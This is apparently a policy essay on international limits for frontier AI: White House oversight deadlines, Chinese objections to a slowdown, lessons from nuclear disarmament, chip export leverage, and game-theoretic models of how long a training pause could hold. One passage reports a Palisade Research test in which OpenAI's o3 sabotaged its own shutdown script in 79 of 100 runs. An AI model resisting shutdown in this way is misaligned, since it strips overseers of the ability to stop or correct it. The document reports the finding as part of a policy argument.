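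In the White House accord, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) made promises about supervision. They later agreed on deadlines, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. By the end of 2026, each company must set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor. By the end of January 2027, it must have minimum standards for internal controls, and a board committee must have met to review compliance. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. None of these requirements limits the size of the models a company can train.

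Ansari's demand is much stronger. In November, after a warning from Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, she called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But she is one Democratic representative and was not speaking for the government.

Chinese experts have objected to slowing down AI for reasons that go beyond chips. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, several of them discussed essays that Amodei and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had published on 30 November. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that Gong Ke, director of an AI strategy institute, wanted evidence and market conditions to set the pace rather than appeals from powerful people with their own interests. He suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reporting.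 Xue Lan of Tsinghua University agreed that AI had already begun to help improve itself, but he too preferred supervision to a slowdown.

Gao Wen told the forum that development mattered more than anything else. He and the other experts were not stating government policy, though he sits on a national advisory committee on AI. He would restrict only systems that might exceed the limits of their design or change their own goals. The scope of such a rule would depend on what a system can do, so it would spare large models that are harmless. But capabilities are difficult to predict, which led Scher and colleagues to propose capping compute instead. Their cap would stop some of the development that Gao wants to protect.

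## How far the disarmament record applies to compute limits

Since 1946, arms-control diplomacy has mostly dealt with weapons that governments ordered, paid for and kept on their own bases. But private companies build frontier AI and sell it to millions of people. Precedents from nuclear or biological weapons may therefore be misleading, especially about how easily a state could use a limit on AI for other purposes.

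### Where AI differs from nuclear weapons

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan for lessons about technologies such as AI, and they list where the comparison fails. States owned nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas companies lead the development of AI and would probably continue it whatever governments did. This makes capture more likely, because companies have their own aims. A developer whose largest model falls just under a proposed cap has good reason to support the cap. But private developers also make it easier to test whether a sponsor is sincere. A government that proposes a limit its own companies are fighting does itself visible political harm, so it is less likely to be acting for show.

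The economic value of atomic energy was unclear in the 1940s, whereas AI is already a major commercial technology. A limit on training is therefore a trade measure as well. A government could use it to protect its own industry or hold back a competitor's, which also makes capture more likely.

Verification is also harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. A state could detect another's nuclear tests and missile deployments from outside, and governments could control the nuclear supply chain without disrupting much other industry. The more an agreement depends on inspectors entering a rival's buildings, the more easily its sponsor can include a joker, in this case a demand for access that it expects the rival to refuse. The rival can also dismiss a reasonable demand as spying. A high compute cap would reduce this problem.

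Once a state can retaliate after any attack, more nuclear weapons add little strategic value, so it can accept a ceiling above that point without feeling much less safe. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious equivalent for AI. If every advance brings an advantage, each side will judge a cap mainly by who is ahead when it starts, which again favours capture. This would change if governments came to believe, as Scher and colleagues do, that AI beyond some point endangers its owner too.

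That belief is harder to spread than fear of the bomb was. The bomb had already destroyed two cities when the 1946 talks began, while Zaidi and Dafoe describe the accident risks of AI as subtle, dependent on theory or "fantastic seeming". A government that doubts a danger will suspect the motives of anyone who cites it, as the Chinese delegation apparently did in Geneva in 2024.

A few differences make capture less likely. AI research is more public than the Manhattan Project, and the great powers know more about each other than they did in 1946, so aims should be harder to hide. Zaidi and Dafoe also thought in 2021 that the great powers' interests were less sharply opposed than in 1946. That looks doubtful now that the American president talks about AI as a race with one winner.

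### Chips as leverage

Because few companies make advanced AI chips, the governments that regulate those companies can limit other countries' computing power without a treaty. The United States restricted chip sales to China without needing China's consent, and the restrictions did not limit American developers.

China has its own leverage through raw materials. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported in November 2026 that Beijing had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the suspension was due to end that month. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the latest American chip rules to strain relations between the two countries.

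This gives a sponsor more to offer than in most disarmament talks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised its members access to civilian nuclear technology, and a compute treaty could similarly promise chips to countries that accept inspection. Countries with neither chips nor important minerals would have strong reason to ask for that promise. But if Washington trades chip access for minerals or tariff cuts, it will have less to offer in return for inspections.

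### The argument against counting and capping

Some American critics want Washington to use this leverage alone and not negotiate limits at all. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, make this case for the National Institute for Public Policy, a research institute in Virginia. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and treaties can cap. In their view it is a general-purpose capability that rests on a country's chips, factories, skilled people and electricity. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, and an inspector would see no difference. (They disclose that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, largely wrote the section containing this argument.)

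Dodge and Hochberg also believe that China would use an agreement to gain ground. They argue that American courts and officials would enforce the rules at home, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese developers ignored them. They cite German violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet cheating on nuclear agreements. China is also behind in the most advanced models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down. They want the United States to deny China chips, cloud services, software and talent as broadly as possible, while developing its own AI as fast as it can.

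Their fear of cheating is reasonable, as the secret Soviet germ weapons programme showed. They are also right that some limits would favour a follower, such as a cap set just above China's largest models. But their phishing example is about using a finished model, whereas a compute cap applies to training.

Dodge and Hochberg's own policy depends on counting chips, as a cap would. To keep chips from China, officials must know where they are and who is renting them, and Dodge and Hochberg also want to control "the chips already in the wild". They admit that enforcement is leaky today. An embargo can tolerate more leaks than a cap because it only has to slow the rival down. But a treaty would let inspectors into Chinese data centres, which an embargo can't do.

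An embargo also leaves American models unrestricted. Dodge and Hochberg describe a test by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model, when not explicitly told to allow shutdown, sabotaged its shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. They conclude that controlling the spread of such technology is "incredibly important", yet they recommend building it as quickly as possible.

Their claim that Beijing strongly wants AI arms control also fits poorly with its hostile response to Amodei's essay later in 2026. Beijing makes the opposite charge, that Washington uses safety to contain China. Lizzi Lee said in the Los Angeles Times report that both countries want "to make sure the other side cannot establish a tech chokepoint over them". Both accusations are plausible, but neither shows how the accused government would respond to an even-handed offer.

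### How long an agreement could last

Even an agreement that both countries wanted might not hold for long. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, starts the pause when the leader's AI can automate machine-learning engineering. Both countries then stop making their models more capable but continue safety research. (He used Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft.)

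The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. Suppose the gap is 100 points, the follower's own research closes 3.4 points a month, and diffusion closes 13.3 per cent of whatever gap is left. The follower starts at almost 17 points a month, a pace that would close the gap in six months. By the time the gap is down to 50, the pace has dropped to about 10 points, and near the end it is only 3.4. If the leader stands still, catching up takes about 12 months. In general, the time needed is

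T = ln(1 + dG/a) / d

where G is the gap, a is the follower's own research speed and d is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Gan's full model also lets research speed up over time, but he chose its inputs to give the same 12 months.

The leader therefore has up to 12 months to discover that the follower is cheating and restart its own programme. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and research capacity every year. So a secret programme that started later would run faster, and the leader would have less time to respond, even though the gap between the two countries' known models had not changed.

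He then asks whether either country would choose to cheat. He gives each outcome a value for each country:

- 3.2 for cheating successfully
- 2.5 for a pause that both keep, before the cost of monitoring
- 1.0 for an open race
- 0.6 for waiting while the other advances

If a country is caught cheating in time, the result is a race, which is worth 1.0 to it. Cheating without being caught in time is worth 3.2, and a pause is worth 2.5. If p is the chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p) on average, which is no better than the pause once p reaches about 32 per cent. Monitoring must provide at least that chance, so it has to become more intensive as the time available for catching a cheat shrinks. Each country will accept a monitoring burden of at most 1.5, the difference in value between a pause and a race.

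| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the pause after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months of the pause, the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months and the cost has reached 1.5. From then on, both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

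The 18.9-month date depends heavily on Gan's inputs. He chose the values and the monitoring cost for illustration rather than estimating them.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
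| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is a decisive gain. But in his own simulation of a 36-month pause, a leader that restarted only at the end would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. He assumes that inspectors raise no false alarms, and he counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the exposure of secrets, which was a large part of the Soviet objection in 1946. A 32 per cent chance of detection is also low for a technology that might cause a catastrophe. If governments insisted on 90 per cent, monitoring would use about 5.2 units of resources from the first day, more than three times what either side would accept.

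Gan's general point is more reliable than his date. If computing power keeps growing, the same inspections provide less security each year. The leader will have good reason to ask for more access, and the follower may see the request as spying or as an excuse to leave the agreement. Freezing chip stocks would stop the catch-up time from shrinking, but it would also preserve the leader's advantage in chips.

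### What governments could lose by waiting

Barnett's August 2026 paper covers the period before any agreement and lists fifteen developments that could make it much harder or impossible for governments to restrain AI later. He judges five almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Six more would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips and society's dependence on AI.

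Only four are reversible, and three of these are political: the influence of AI companies, states' refusal to accept inspection, and weak enforcement. Governments that wait for better relations before acting would therefore lose technical options that they might never recover, while the change they are waiting for could still come later.

Barnett thinks nobody can say in advance where the points of no return are, so he wants governments to prepare now by tracking existing chips, requiring new ones to report their location, and encouraging small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. They would also develop ways to check what chips are doing and share information with rivals. None of this would limit AI yet, and he expects the costs to be fairly small.

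The argument for preparation is persuasive, but because the deadline is unknown, a sponsor could claim urgency at almost any date and rush others into accepting its text, as Baruch tried to do in December 1946. Barnett's advice also favours some countries over others. He wants chipmaking to stay concentrated in a few places and chipmaking machines kept out of countries unlikely to accept inspection. This would make chips easier to track, but it is close to current American policy towards China, so Chinese officials could reasonably ask what they would get in return.

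### Four ways to design an agreement

The historical evidence about which designs resist capture is thin. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the Baruch Plan is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome, and that historians have written less about the Soviet side. There are few other disarmament cases, and people usually choose them because they are well known. This leaves out proposals that governments quietly dropped and any limits that worked without attracting attention. The well-known cases can therefore show how a design might go wrong, but not how often designs do.

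Small, equal steps reduce what either side can lose by going first. The 1963 test ban went further by starting every party's duties on the same day. The incident channel between the United States and China is a very small step of this kind. The main drawback is delay, while algorithms improve and chips spread.

Steps that look equal can have unequal effects, as the equal percentage cuts in troops that Moscow proposed in 1948 would have had. A state could also use the claim that the other had not completed a step as an excuse to stop partway. A fixed timetable would remove that excuse, but it would commit each state to continue even if it suspected the other of cheating. Small steps still seem the best way to begin, provided states can undo the early ones.

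**Separable agreements** let governments settle one subject without waiting for the rest. Separating biological from chemical weapons led to a treaty on biological weapons in under four years, though one without inspectors. By Bessent's account, Trump and Xi agreed on human involvement in military decisions without settling their dispute over chips. But each side uses up easy concessions it might have traded for harder ones. A government can also choose only subjects that require nothing of it, then cite those agreements when critics ask about training.

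Negotiating a training cap separately from chip export controls would probably prevent a cap, because China has little reason to accept one while the United States restricts its access to chips. A promise of access could make a cap acceptable, much as the promise of a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction helped to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent in 1995. But that zone was never created, so China should receive the chips as the limits take effect.

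**A small first group** needs agreement from fewer governments. Barnett thinks the United States and China could agree first and then bring in their allies. He points to the START treaties on nuclear arms, in which Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive monitoring despite deep distrust. But most countries would have no part in writing rules that affect them. If AI development spread to more countries, a two-country agreement would also cover less of it.

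The two leaders could use their position to protect a shared advantage, as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would make this easy because each leader could veto any change. A two-country agreement would also leave out the Netherlands and Taiwan, whose companies dominate important parts of chip production. The two countries could probably write workable inspection rules for themselves, but others would have little reason to join without guaranteed access to chips and some say over later changes.

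If states agreed in advance on a rule for changing the threshold, no single state could keep an outdated cap in place. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets a qualified majority speed up cuts in chemicals it already covers, and the decision binds every party. Great powers may not accept this loss of control, especially if the rule could tighten limits on their own developers.

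Such a rule also needs a measure of algorithmic progress, and estimates vary widely. To stay equally strict, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall after one year to about 3.3×10²³ at the slowest rate that Barnett cites, or to 1.7×10²² at the fastest. Whoever supplied the estimate could change the cap by a factor of twenty. Developers would also have reason to hide their best methods.

The rule could instead lower the cap automatically each year by the lowest credible estimate and require a vote for any larger cut, so that a veto could block only the larger cut. Gan suggests a similar tightening for inspections, because detecting cheating within ten months would be soon enough at the start of his pause but too late a year into it. A follower might still refuse a schedule that tightened every year while the leader kept its existing models.
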